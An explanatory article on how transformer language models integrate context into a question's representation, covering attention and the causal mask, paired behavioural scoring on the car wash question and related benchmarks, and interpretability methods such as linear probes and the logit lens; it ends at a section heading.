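# How transformer language models integrate context into the representation of a question, and how causal interventions test it

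## How a transformer carries context to the end of a question

Suppose someone gives a language model the sentence "John is going fishing, so he walks over to the bank" and then asks, "Can he make an ATM transaction?" The right answer is no, because a man going fishing is probably walking to a riverbank. The question contains no sign of this, and on its own it even suggests yes, because banks and ATMs go together in most text. The cue, the part of the context that determines the answer, is the word "fishing" near the start of the prompt. Its effect has to reach the end of the prompt, where the model produces its reply.

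In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) use this prompt to illustrate what they call contextualization errors. Contextualization is the change in a model's internal record of a word as that record takes in information from other words. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) note that newer models are much less likely than older ones to make mistakes involving fishing and banks. The example is still useful because the path that information from "fishing" must take is short enough to trace by hand, and models process longer prompts through the same mechanisms.

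### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Tokens are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model generates text by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017.

The model starts by looking up a vector, a list of *d* numbers, for each token. At this stage "bank" gets the same vector whether John is fishing or paying in a cheque. The vectors then pass through *L* layers, often a few dozen, and each layer revises every token's vector. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer. The hidden states can be pictured as a grid, with the prompt's tokens running from left to right, the layers from bottom to top, and one hidden state in each cell.

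Write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the hidden state of token *i* after layer $\ell$. Each layer has two sublayers, attention and a small feed-forward network that researchers usually call the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). With the symbols slightly simplified, the update that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* is

$$m_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}\left(h_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_i^{\ell-1}\right)$$

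$$h_i^{\ell} = m_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}\left(m_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $m_i^{\ell}$ is the state halfway through the layer. Both sublayers add to the old state and leave the sum in place, which is why researchers also call the running total at a token its residual stream. (The equations omit layer normalization, a rescaling step that modern models apply before each sublayer.)

Attention moves information between tokens. A layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and the sublayer adds up their outputs. One head, at token *i*, computes

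$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W h_j^{\ell-1}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}$$

The query $q_i$ is computed from the state of the token being updated, the key $k_j$ is computed from the state of a token it can attend to, and $d_h$ is the length of both vectors. The weight $a_{ij}$ is large when the query and key match well. The matrix *W* determines which aspects of the other token's state the head copies. At "bank", a head whose queries match words for activities could put most of its weight on "fishing" and add some information from that token's state to the state of "bank". The weights sum to one, so a head that puts most of its weight on one token has little left for the rest.

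The MLP works on each position separately, so it can turn a mixture of "bank" and "fishing" into something closer to "riverside" only after attention has combined the two in one hidden state. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel through which a transformer's components pass information across layers and positions. For a fact about the first sentence to affect the answer, some attention head has to read it from one hidden state and write it into another.

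In both attention formulas, the index stops at *i* because of the causal mask, which lets each token read only from itself and earlier tokens. A hidden state therefore depends only on the text up to its own position, a property that *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) relies on to reconstruct prompts. In the example, "fishing" precedes "bank", so the state of "bank" can include information about it. If the prompt had said that John walks over to the bank before saying that he is going fishing, the state of "bank" would contain no information about the fishing trip at any layer. As Ok and Lee (2026) explain in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, later tokens can read earlier states but cannot update them.

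Actual models differ in detail. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several variants, including MLPs split into many specialized "experts" and attention heads that share keys and values. Raschka notes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that recent open-weight models remain similar in structure to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. In these variants, information still moves rightwards and up the grid.

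### From the final token to an answer

The model takes its next word from a single cell of the grid, the top right one. This is the last-layer state of the final token, which in the example is the question mark. The output step multiplies that state, after normalization, by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each token *v* thereby gets a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

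$$z_v = w_v \cdot \mathrm{norm}\left(h_n^{L}\right), \qquad p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

where *n* is the position of the final token and $w_v$ the row for *v*. A yes/no question turns on two of these scores. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves

$$\log \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})} = z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}} = \left(w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}\right) \cdot \mathrm{norm}\left(h_n^{L}\right)$$

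This is the log-odds gap, measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. At a gap of zero, the two answers are equally probable. At +2 nats, "yes" is about 7.4 times as probable as "no", and −2 nats reverses the ratio.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a model predicts the next token from the last token's state alone. Other tokens' states affect the prediction only by influencing that state. In the example of John and the bank, a model could work out the correct meaning of "bank" at that word's position and still answer wrongly if the information never reached the question mark, which is the last token.

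The gap between the "yes" and "no" logits is also a sum, because the final state is the question mark's starting vector plus everything the attention heads and MLPs have added at that position. Ferrando and colleagues use this to split each logit into one contribution per component. Some components may push towards "no" because of the fishing trip while others push towards "yes" because "bank" and "ATM" often occur together, and the answer depends on the total.

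### Two steps that have to happen in order

The natural route from "fishing" to the answer has two steps. First, the model must add information from "fishing" to its representation of "bank", so that it comes to represent a riverside. Then the model must add information from "bank" to its representations of the question's tokens. In Lepori and colleagues' account, the second step depends on the first, so the model must finish contextualizing "bank" before it integrates information from "bank" into the final token.

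The update equation computes attention in each layer from the previous layer's states. If the riverside sense appears in the state of "bank" only at layer 20, a question token that attends to "bank" at layer 5 gets the layer-4 state, in which the two senses may still be mixed or the financial one may dominate. The question token can get the riverside sense only from layer 21 onwards, which leaves fewer layers to compute what a riverside implies for cash machines and pass the result to the output step.

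This restriction applies even when the model has already computed the layer-20 state of "bank", as it may have if it processes a long text piece by piece and reaches the question later. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) notes that a layer can use representations from lower layers but not the higher-level ones already available. The restriction makes processing a prompt faster. Because layer 5 needs only the output of layer 4, a computer can work out layer 5 for all the prompt's tokens at once. If the question's tokens needed the layer-20 state of "bank" at layer 5, the computer would have to finish twenty layers for "bank" first.

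Mozer and colleagues describe the same limit on the grid: each cell is influenced only by cells in lower layers, at its own position or earlier ones. In their version of the bank example, the model settles the sense of "bank" at the sixth block, so blocks one to five of every later token can't use it. Each further inference that builds on the last one moves at least one layer up, so the number of layers limits how many the model can chain. A model that doesn't have to answer at once can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning first, though this takes extra text. If it writes "this is a river bank", those words enter the bottom of the grid as new tokens, and every later token can read them from the first layer.

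The architecture also permits routes other than the one through "bank". Attention can bring information from "fishing" and "bank" together at the question mark, or combine it at "ATM" and then carry the result to the question mark. A model can therefore answer correctly even if the representation at "bank" remains ambiguous. The equations don't determine which route a trained model takes, so experiments are needed to find out.

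### Present, readable and used

The question representation is the set of hidden states at the question's tokens, especially the final token. It spans many cells of the grid, from "Can" to the question mark and from the first layer to the last. We can examine whether it integrates the context by comparing the fishing prompt with one in which John is going to pay in a cheque. These prompts are a minimal pair, meaning that they differ by one small edit that reverses the correct answer. Three claims about such a pair are easy to confuse.

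The weakest claim is that the context is present, meaning that editing it changes the question representation at all. This is almost guaranteed for the final token. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, in a standard transformer with random starting parameters and ordinary training, different prompts give different last-token states with probability one. They treat the squared distance between the two states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw has zero probability of hitting. It is not zero everywhere, because an attention head at the last position can be set to read from the first word on which the prompts differ, and this separates the two states. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, then preserves the property. Exceptions require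 a contrived setup, such as two words with identical starting vectors, or rounding of the numbers.

The final state therefore contains a trace of "fishing" even when the model answers "yes". Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result for BERT, an earlier transformer without a causal mask, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. On the mild assumption that no two of BERT's word representations are identical, they contain as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. Because information is present in this sense whether or not the model answers correctly, its presence doesn't explain the model's errors.

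A stronger claim is that the context is readable, meaning that one simple procedure can determine from the state which kind of bank is meant across many prompts. The usual procedure is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. Researchers disagree about how simple a probe must be. Pimentel and colleagues argue that the best-performing probe is always the right choice, because it gives the closest estimate of the information in the state, and that "ease of extraction" still needs a proper definition. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes, since a powerful one may compute the property itself. Simple probes also suit the present question because attention heads and MLPs begin by multiplying the state by a matrix, so the next layer can directly access whatever a linear probe can find.

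Being within reach is still short of being used. The context is used if it changes the answer, or at least moves the log-odds gap. For the last-layer state the difference between readable and used is a matter of geometry. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the normalized final states for the two prompts. The edit then changes the log-odds gap by

$$\left(w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}\right) \cdot \delta$$

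If $\delta$ is at right angles to $w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}$, the edit doesn't change the odds between "yes" and "no", however large and consistent $\delta$ is. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses this to explain how a probe and a model's output step can disagree. The probe learns its direction from labelled examples, while the output step has only the difference between its two answer rows. Information in an earlier layer affects the answer only if later layers use it, and they may not. Barez and colleagues mention information left over from earlier processing that later computation never uses, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes distinguishing represented from used information among its principles for the field.

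There is a formula for the shortfall. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) takes the correct value *V*, the hidden state *H* from which the model answers and the model's choice *Y*, and defines routing efficiency as

$$\eta = \frac{I(V;Y)}{I(V;H)}$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The ratio lies between 0 and 1, because the choice can contain no more information about the correct value than the state behind it. Taken literally the denominator is too generous. If different prompts always give different states, then $I(V;H)$ is simply everything the prompt determines about the answer, including what no layer could extract. In practice the paper estimates the denominator from the performance of probes, which makes the ratio a comparison between what is readable and what is used.

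A wrong answer about John can arise in four ways, and one error may involve several of them. First, "bank" may incorporate "fishing" too late, after the question's tokens have attended to "bank". This is the race conditions hypothesis of Lepori and colleagues. Second, a token the answer depends on may come before the cue, so the causal mask keeps the cue out of that token's state. Ok and Lee argue that this happens in multiple-choice prompts that put the options before the passage. Third, the question representation may contain the cue in readable form, but later layers may fail to route it into the decision. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) gives this diagnosis for questions with an unstated requirement. Fourth, the cue may move the log-odds gap in the right direction, but too little to overcome a stronger association. This fits the finding in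 *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) that an unstated requirement "nudges decisions rather than governing them".

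## How answers alone reveal that context was not integrated

Suppose someone asks a model whether John, on his way to fish, can make an ATM transaction at the bank, and the model replies "no". The reply is right, but it is weak evidence that the model used the fishing trip, because a model that always says "no" or always picks the more cautious option would also get it right. Similarly, if most of the right answers in a test are "yes", a model that always says "yes" does well without using the context.

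Question pairs detect the simplest of these habits. The tester asks two questions with different right answers about the same context, such as whether John can use an ATM at the bank and whether he can cast a line there, and gives credit only when both answers are right. A model that always answers "no" scores zero. A model that guesses at random gets 25% of the pairs right, compared with 50% of single questions.

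The two questions still contain different words, and "ATM" or "cast a line" may suggest an answer by itself. The minimal pair of John fishing and John paying in a cheque avoids this because the question stays the same. A model that ignores the cue answers "yes" with the same probability $p$ in both prompts, so it gets both right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25% whatever the value of $p$.

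### The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that they wanted to wash a car, added that "the car wash is 50 meters away" and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that all four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The goal of washing the car is the cue that settles the answer, but it does so through a requirement not stated in the prompt. People nearly always walk a distance of 50 metres.

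Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to many models. On a single run, 42 of them answered "walk". In ten further runs per model, five models answered correctly every time and 33 never did. Perplexity's Sonar was one of the eleven that answered "drive" on the first run. Its argument was that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy, and driving 50 metres therefore pollutes less. In the ten later runs, Sonar gave the same argument but concluded "walk" every time. Scoring only the first answer would have credited Sonar with reasoning it did not do.

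*The Model Says Walk*, by Li and colleagues, is the fullest study of this question and others like it. The first version relied on a broad benchmark of 500 prompts. The revision, which includes new data from July 2026, added a smaller and more careful set of pairs, and several of the first version's conclusions did not fully hold up.

### Scoring both halves of a pair

Li and colleagues match each prompt in which a constraint applies with one in which it doesn't. For the car wash, the second prompt might have the user picking up a gift card there, an errand that doesn't require the car. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the model picks the constraint-respecting answer ("drive") when the constraint is active, and $p_R$ the probability that it picks the same answer when the constraint is removed. Selectivity is the difference, and balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two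 halves:

$$S = p_A - p_R, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{p_A + (1 - p_R)}{2} = \frac{1 + S}{2}$$

A model can miss a constraint that applies (under-activation, with rate $1 - p_A$) or follow one that doesn't (over-activation, with rate $p_R$). Selectivity also equals the share of pairs with both answers right minus the share with both wrong, so it is zero for a model that guesses at random or always gives the same answer.

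Most tests of hidden constraints include only the first kind of prompt and report $p_A$ as accuracy. Subtracting balanced accuracy from it gives the amount by which this flatters the model:

$$p_A - \frac{1 + S}{2} = \frac{p_A + p_R - 1}{2} = \frac{p_R - (1 - p_A)}{2}$$

This is half the difference between the over-activation rate and the under-activation rate. A model looks better than it is if most of its errors are overcautious, and worse if most are missed constraints.

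A model that always says "drive" does so with probability 1 whether or not the constraint applies. Its ordinary accuracy is 100%, but its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 50%. Ordinary accuracy therefore overstates its performance by 50 points, the maximum possible. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is a less extreme case. On the revision's new pairs, it chose the constraint-respecting answer with probability 0.92 when the constraint applied and 0.31 when it didn't. Its selectivity is therefore 0.61 and its balanced accuracy is about 0.81, about 11 points below the 0.92 that a one-sided test would have reported.

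### Varying the distance

A model that uses the constraint should recommend driving to the car wash at any distance. Li and colleagues tested this by varying the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where the right choice does depend on distance. At each step they measured the log-odds gap between "walk" and "drive" before the model could write any reasoning. Measuring the gap requires access to the model's probabilities, so they used open-weight models.

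If the constraint determined the answer, the car wash curve would be flat and always on the "drive" side, while the coffee shop curve would fall from "walk" to "drive" as the distance grew. In all seven models of the revised study, both curves fell, and the correlation between them ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. At 10 metres, the six models in the first version favoured walking to the car wash by 2.4 to 12.8 nats, or odds of at least 11 to 1. They switched to "drive" between 800 metres and 3 kilometres. Beyond that point they were right about the car wash, but they would also have recommended driving the same distance to the coffee shop.

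Correlation is a limited measure here because it doesn't change when a whole curve moves up or down. The car wash curves were closer to "drive" than the coffee shop curves, by 1.9 to 13.4 nats on average in those six models. So the goal shifted the answer toward driving, in one model by a great deal, but it didn't rule out walking.

This makes one headline figure from the first version look too strong. The first version reported that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal. The researchers calculated this ratio by replacing one part of the prompt at a time and comparing the resulting changes in the log-odds gap. The changes from replacing the goal were noisy and small, as little as 0.2 nats, so dividing by them made the ratio large and noisy. The ratio also ignores the direction of the changes. When the researchers replaced the goal with a neutral one, all six models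 moved towards "walk", as expected if the goal of washing the car had been pushing them towards "drive".

A short distance doesn't always override a constraint. In another sweep from the first version, the errand involved a sofa, which nobody can carry on foot, and the models chose the feasible option no matter how near the destination was.

### Five hundred prompts and their weaknesses

To find out which constraints models have trouble with, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). Its prompts combine four kinds of misleading detail (something is near, is fast, is cheap, or has a name that sounds right) with five kinds of constraint. Presence constraints require an object to be in a particular place, like the car at the car wash. In the other four kinds, the chosen means can't do the job, a precondition doesn't hold, a service doesn't cover the need, or a step or time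 is wrong. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times, and another model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, judged the answers.

Presence constraints were the hardest. In the revised analysis, accuracy was 61.5% on them, compared with 82 to 93% on the other four kinds. They also ranked last in the first version, at 44.4%, under a stricter rule that counted a prompt as solved only if all ten answers were right.

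The first version also reported that a slight hint in HOB, such as emphasis on "my car", raised strict accuracy from 59.2% to 74.5%, which suggested that models had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it. Twelve of the fourteen models did worse when the constraint was removed, which suggested that many of their right answers came from a preference for the option that took more effort. Telling models to list the necessary conditions before answering helped two of the three models tested.

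All three depend on how well the prompts and the judge worked. For the revision, the researchers audited 100 of HOB's pairs and found that only 4 were minimal. An example in the first version shows how the prompts in a pair could differ in more than the constraint. In one prompt, the user needs to move a 500-pound gun safe upstairs and asks whether to carry it alone or hire movers. In the other, the user mentions a desk lamp and asks only for the quickest way, without naming either option. The answer key accepts both options for the lamp, so hiring movers would be an odd answer but would still count as correct. A drop in accuracy between two such prompts could come from the missing constraint or from any of the other changes.

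The judge was less reliable than it had seemed. The paper's first version reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.95 between the judge and human annotators over 24,500 answers (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1). When two annotators re-graded 300 answers for the revision without seeing the judge's grades, kappa averaged 0.79. Agreement was lowest on the prompts without a constraint, which are the evidence for the supposed preference for caution. On those prompts, the two annotators matched the judge on 87% and 75% of answers.

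The researchers then reproduced this sort of error on purpose. They had GPT-5.4 grade answers from their new set of pairs under two rubrics. One described the constraint even when the prompt no longer contained it, and the other was neutral between the two versions of the prompt. Because each answer was a choice between two options, a simple program could determine the correct grade. On prompts without the constraint, the judge's grades matched the program's on all 120 answers under the neutral rubric, but on only 25 of 120 under the other. HOB's own judge was told that the constraint had been removed, so its error rate was probably much lower. Still, a judge given the constraint that a prompt is supposed to test can mark a sensible answer wrong for ignoring it.

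### CORE-100

The new set, CORE-100, contains 100 scenarios in four versions each. The first version leaves an active constraint unstated, the second states it in a sentence, and the third removes it. The fourth is a salience control, which adds a clause drawing attention to the same part of the scenario but leaves the constraint unstated. The researchers drafted the texts with Anthropic's Claude, and 22 trained annotators chose between the options and rated how natural the prompts sounded. The study design kept annotators from comparing versions within a round. Two auditors had to agree that each pair was minimal. Filling the set took three rounds of rating and rewriting, with 54 scenarios passing in the first, 28 in the second and 18 in the third.

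Ten models each answered all 400 prompts seven times. The table lists the models in order of selectivity. Its last column gives the number of scenarios, out of 100, in which the model's most frequent answer was right both with and without the constraint.

| Model | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 88 |
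| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 0.922 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 | 0.913 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 | 0.898 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 | 0.857 | 71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 | 0.826 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 | 0.819 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 63 |
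| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 41 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | 0.934 | – |

Ordinary accuracy would rank Claude Opus 4.6 first, with no errors. It ranks fourth on selectivity because it also answered as if the constraint were present in 18% of answers where it was absent. All ten models score 4 to 11 points higher on ordinary accuracy than on balanced accuracy. The preference for caution that the first version reported therefore holds up on much better pairs. The first version also said that two models showed signs of genuine reasoning because they improved when the constraint was removed. That detail does not hold up, since one of the two, GPT-OSS-120B, ranks eighth of ten here.

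The best models are about as selective as the human raters. However, the human figures are probably higher than a fresh group of raters would achieve, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios and kept the ones on which people agreed.

Presence constraints were again the hardest, with an average selectivity of 0.54 across 16 scenarios, compared with 0.72 to 0.78 for the other kinds. GPT-5.4 respected every active constraint of the other four kinds but only 47% of the presence ones, so all its under-activation came from presence questions like the car wash one. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence scenario right. The researchers call this breakdown exploratory, and 16 scenarios is not many, but the result agrees with HOB.

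#### Drawing attention and stating the constraint

The salience controls are relevant to the first version's claim about hints. If models had the right knowledge and only needed their attention drawn to the relevant object, the added clause should have helped, but it changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.1 points. Stating the constraint raised the weaker models' accuracy by 16 points (Llama 4 Scout) and 11 points (GPT-OSS-120B), and brought every model to at least 95%. (In three quarters of the prompts with an added clause, the clause mistakenly began with a lower-case letter, but this was the same in both versions.) HOB's hints may have worked because some of them added information as well as emphasis. The hint in the gun safe example inserts the words "by myself".

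#### Prompts that seemed to fix the problem

Prompting had looked like an even more effective remedy. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away and got "drive" in 0 of 20 trials. Telling the model to describe the situation, task, action and result in that order, the STAR scheme from job interviews, raised this to 17 of 20. Giving it facts about the user's car and where it was parked, without the scheme, raised it to only 6 of 20. In all 17 successes, the model had written that the task was to get the car to the car wash, which put the missing requirement into the context. In the 3 failures, it had made the person the subject of the task.

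That explanation is plausible, but the experiment includes no case where walking is right, so it can't rule out that STAR just makes the model more likely to say "drive". The effect is also fragile. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, STAR alone produced 100 right answers out of 100. Inside a longer prompt from a commercial product, it produced 0 out of 20 in one arrangement and 6 out of 20 in another. Only 2 of those 6 right answers mentioned that the car had to be there. Another 5 answers mentioned this but didn't recommend driving.

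In the first version of *The Model Says Walk*, asking for the necessary conditions first raised GPT-5.4 from 81.7% to 88.0% on HOB and Llama 4 Scout from 70.3% to 79.3%. The revision tested three such prompts on four models, using both halves of each pair. After correction for multiple testing, only one of the twelve comparisons still showed a gain in selectivity, which was 0.04 for DeepSeek R1 when told to break the goal into steps. Asking DeepSeek R1 for the necessary conditions raised $p_A$ by 0.026 and $p_R$ by 0.036, so the model became more cautious in general and slightly less selective. The same instruction hardly improved GPT-5.4 on active constraints and lowered its selectivity by 0.044. A fourth prompt, which asked the model to imagine that the most prominent object or place was unavailable, raised DeepSeek R1's over-activation by 31 points.

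These results are evidence against the particular prompts more than against prompting in general. Each technique was tested with only one wording, and Claude Opus 4.6 had no room to improve on active constraints. Llama 4 Scout, which had gained the most in the first version, wasn't among the four models.

### Newer models, and people

Models newer than those in the table still sometimes fail the original question. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, a May 2026 blog post by chorrocks, scored 51 single runs as 11 clear passes, 21 clear failures and 19 results in between. Four OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, gave the same wrong answer word for word when reasoning before replying was turned off. In June, Opper's *I want to wash my car* polled models for one answer each. GPT-5.5 recommended "walk" and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 recommended "drive", and both gave the same recommendations in a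 second Opper poll. The question had been famous for months by then, so a right answer from a new model may also reflect discussions of it in the training data.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of recent models. It contains 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out, such as transporting water with a slotted spoon, and surrounds the impossibility with numbers that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 spotted the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%. The researchers kept requests on which a strong model had already failed, so, as they note, the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The set also has no feasible counterparts, which paired scoring would require. A warning in the prompt raised the scores, but the models may have become better at recognizing impossible tasks or may have started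 objecting to possible ones too.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) also looked beyond single answers, testing 18 models in November 2026 on easy questions grouped into families of four. The best five got 96 to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the related questions. Some of that drop is expected, because four independent tries at 97% all succeed only 89% of the time. The questions don't involve hidden constraints, and most of the errors concerned images. Requiring consistency exposes unreliable models, but it catches a model that relies on a fixed preference only if the right answer changes within the family.

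People also get the car wash question wrong. Wunderlich had the data company Rapidata ask 10,000 people, with two buttons and no further context, and 28.5% chose "walk", though some may have clicked without reading. The 71.5% figure for "drive" is also one-sided, because nobody asked the respondents about the coffee shop, and some people would drive there too. The trained raters of CORE-100, who saw both kinds of prompt, missed an active constraint 3.5% of the time and applied one that was absent 9.8% of the time.

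### What answers leave open

All of these experiments change a prompt and record the effect on the answer. They can show that a model doesn't use the cue as it should, and paired scoring can show in which direction it errs, but they can't locate the failure inside the model. Li and colleagues don't claim to have done so.

Behaviour narrows the possible explanations a little. In the car wash question, the goal comes before the distance and the two options, so the causal mask doesn't hide it from any of the tokens that follow. That leaves three of the four explanations for a wrong answer. In the distance sweeps, the goal moves the log-odds gap, but not far enough. This could happen because a stronger association outweighs the cue, because the model works out the requirement too late, or because the requirement only partly reaches the output. On HOB, strict accuracy was 62.8% with strongly worded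 misleading details, 56.2% with medium ones and 59.6% with weak ones. If the misleading details were simply outweighing the cue, weaker ones should have led to higher accuracy. The first version took this as a sign that models fail to consider the constraint at all.

Asking the model again doesn't show whether it integrated the context the first time. Wu and colleagues re-examined cases where four models had noticed an impossibility but gone along with the request anyway. When asked about the physical fact on its own, every model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. So the models had the knowledge, as one would expect given that they had already mentioned the problem. But a new prompt produces new hidden states, so these correct answers don't reveal what the states contained during the failed run. Reasoning aloud causes a similar difficulty, because the final answer then depends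 on text that wasn't in the original prompt.

Two models could give identical answers to the car wash question at every distance even if a trace of "the car must be there" could be read from the final token in only one of them. Telling them apart requires reading the hidden states of the failed run, or changing them and checking whether the answer changes.

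## What probes and interventions on internal states can show

Researchers have five main tools for finding out whether a model incorporated John's fishing trip into its representation of the question when its answer doesn't reveal this. Linear probes, the logit lens and Patchscopes read a hidden state without changing the run that produced it. With attention knockout and activation patching, researchers change the run and measure the effect on the answer.

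### Linear probes

To train a linear probe on the bank example, a researcher collects many prompts in which "bank" means either a riverbank or a financial bank. The researcher records the hidden state *h* at one position and layer in each prompt and labels it with the correct sense. Training then finds a weight vector *w* and a number *b* for which

$$p(\text{river} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

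matches the labels as closely as possible. High accuracy on new prompts shows that, at this layer and position, a weighted sum of the numbers in the state separates the two kinds of prompt.

The separation may have a trivial cause. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that labels "walk" a verb because it has memorized the word, without using any grammatical information in the state. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give each word in the vocabulary a random label, relabel the text to match and train the probe again. With random labels, the probe can succeed only by memorizing. They subtract this control accuracy from the real accuracy and call the result selectivity. We call it the "control gap" here to avoid confusion with the unrelated behavioural selectivity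 of the previous section. In their tests on parts of speech, linear probes had larger control gaps than MLP probes of similar accuracy. The state may still contain the property when the gap is small, but as Barez and colleagues explain, we can't tell whether the probe used the property or something else.

Pimentel and colleagues object that these controls don't resemble real language. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, though it can be either. The same problem arises with "bank", which would get a single random label although the real task is to tell its two senses apart. A better control here would give random labels to the cue words, such as "fishing", "kayaking" and "loan". If a probe on the state of "bank" learns those labels as easily as the real ones, it may only be detecting which cue word appeared.

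Even a probe that does not memorize can rely on other words that tend to appear with the cue. For example, prompts about fishing mention boats and weather more often than prompts about cheques do. Minimal pairs remove most of this extra wording, and testing the probe on cue words absent from training shows whether it has found something the cues share.

A probe that passes all these checks still doesn't show that the model uses the information. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) gave the 64-layer model Qwen3.6-27B a table that paired languages with symbols, then a short passage in one of the languages, then a question. Some questions required the model to identify the language, while another asked only whether the passage contained a question mark. A single linear probe, trained on all the question types together, identified the language from the states at the end of the prompt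 with 81% accuracy when the model had to name it. When the model only had to check for a question mark, the answer didn't depend on the language, but the probe still identified it with 58% accuracy, compared with 9% for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. For the state of the final token *n* after layer $\ell$, it gives the probabilities

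$$p^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}\left(h_n^{\ell}\right)\right)$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix whose rows are the vectors $w_v$ for the tokens in the vocabulary. The log-odds gap is again the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits. No training is necessary, and at the last layer the result is the model's actual output.

If the gap turns from "yes" to "no" at layer 20, the output step would favour "no" when applied to that layer's state, though later layers may still reverse this. If the gap is near zero at layer 10, the state may still store the cue in directions that the output step doesn't use. The lens is least informative in early layers, where states differ most from those the output step normally receives. A variant called the tuned lens first applies a fitted map, $A^{\ell} h + b^{\ell}$, which predicts the last-layer state from the current one. This improves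 its predictions of the answer, but the map can use anything that correlates with the final state, so an accurate prediction doesn't show that the model has already computed the answer by that layer.

Mazaheri used another variant, which multiplies each state by an average of how later layers transform it. The results depended heavily on how he scored them. The language's name ranked higher among all tokens when the task required the language, and this difference peaked at layer 26 when he measured it by percentile rank but at layer 41 when he used the logarithm of the rank. Percentile rank barely distinguishes first place from twenty-fifth in a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens.

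He also compared how interventions changed the lens reading and the model's answers. At layer 39, he replaced the whole hidden state, the attention output or the output of one attention head with its counterpart from a prompt in another language. All three shifted the lens reading towards the new language by amounts within 12% of one another. Replacing the whole state moved the margin between candidate answers by 2.56 nats, but replacing the other two moved it by only 0.44 and 0.35 nats. A large change in a lens reading is therefore poor evidence of a large effect on the answer.

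### Patchscopes and descriptions in words

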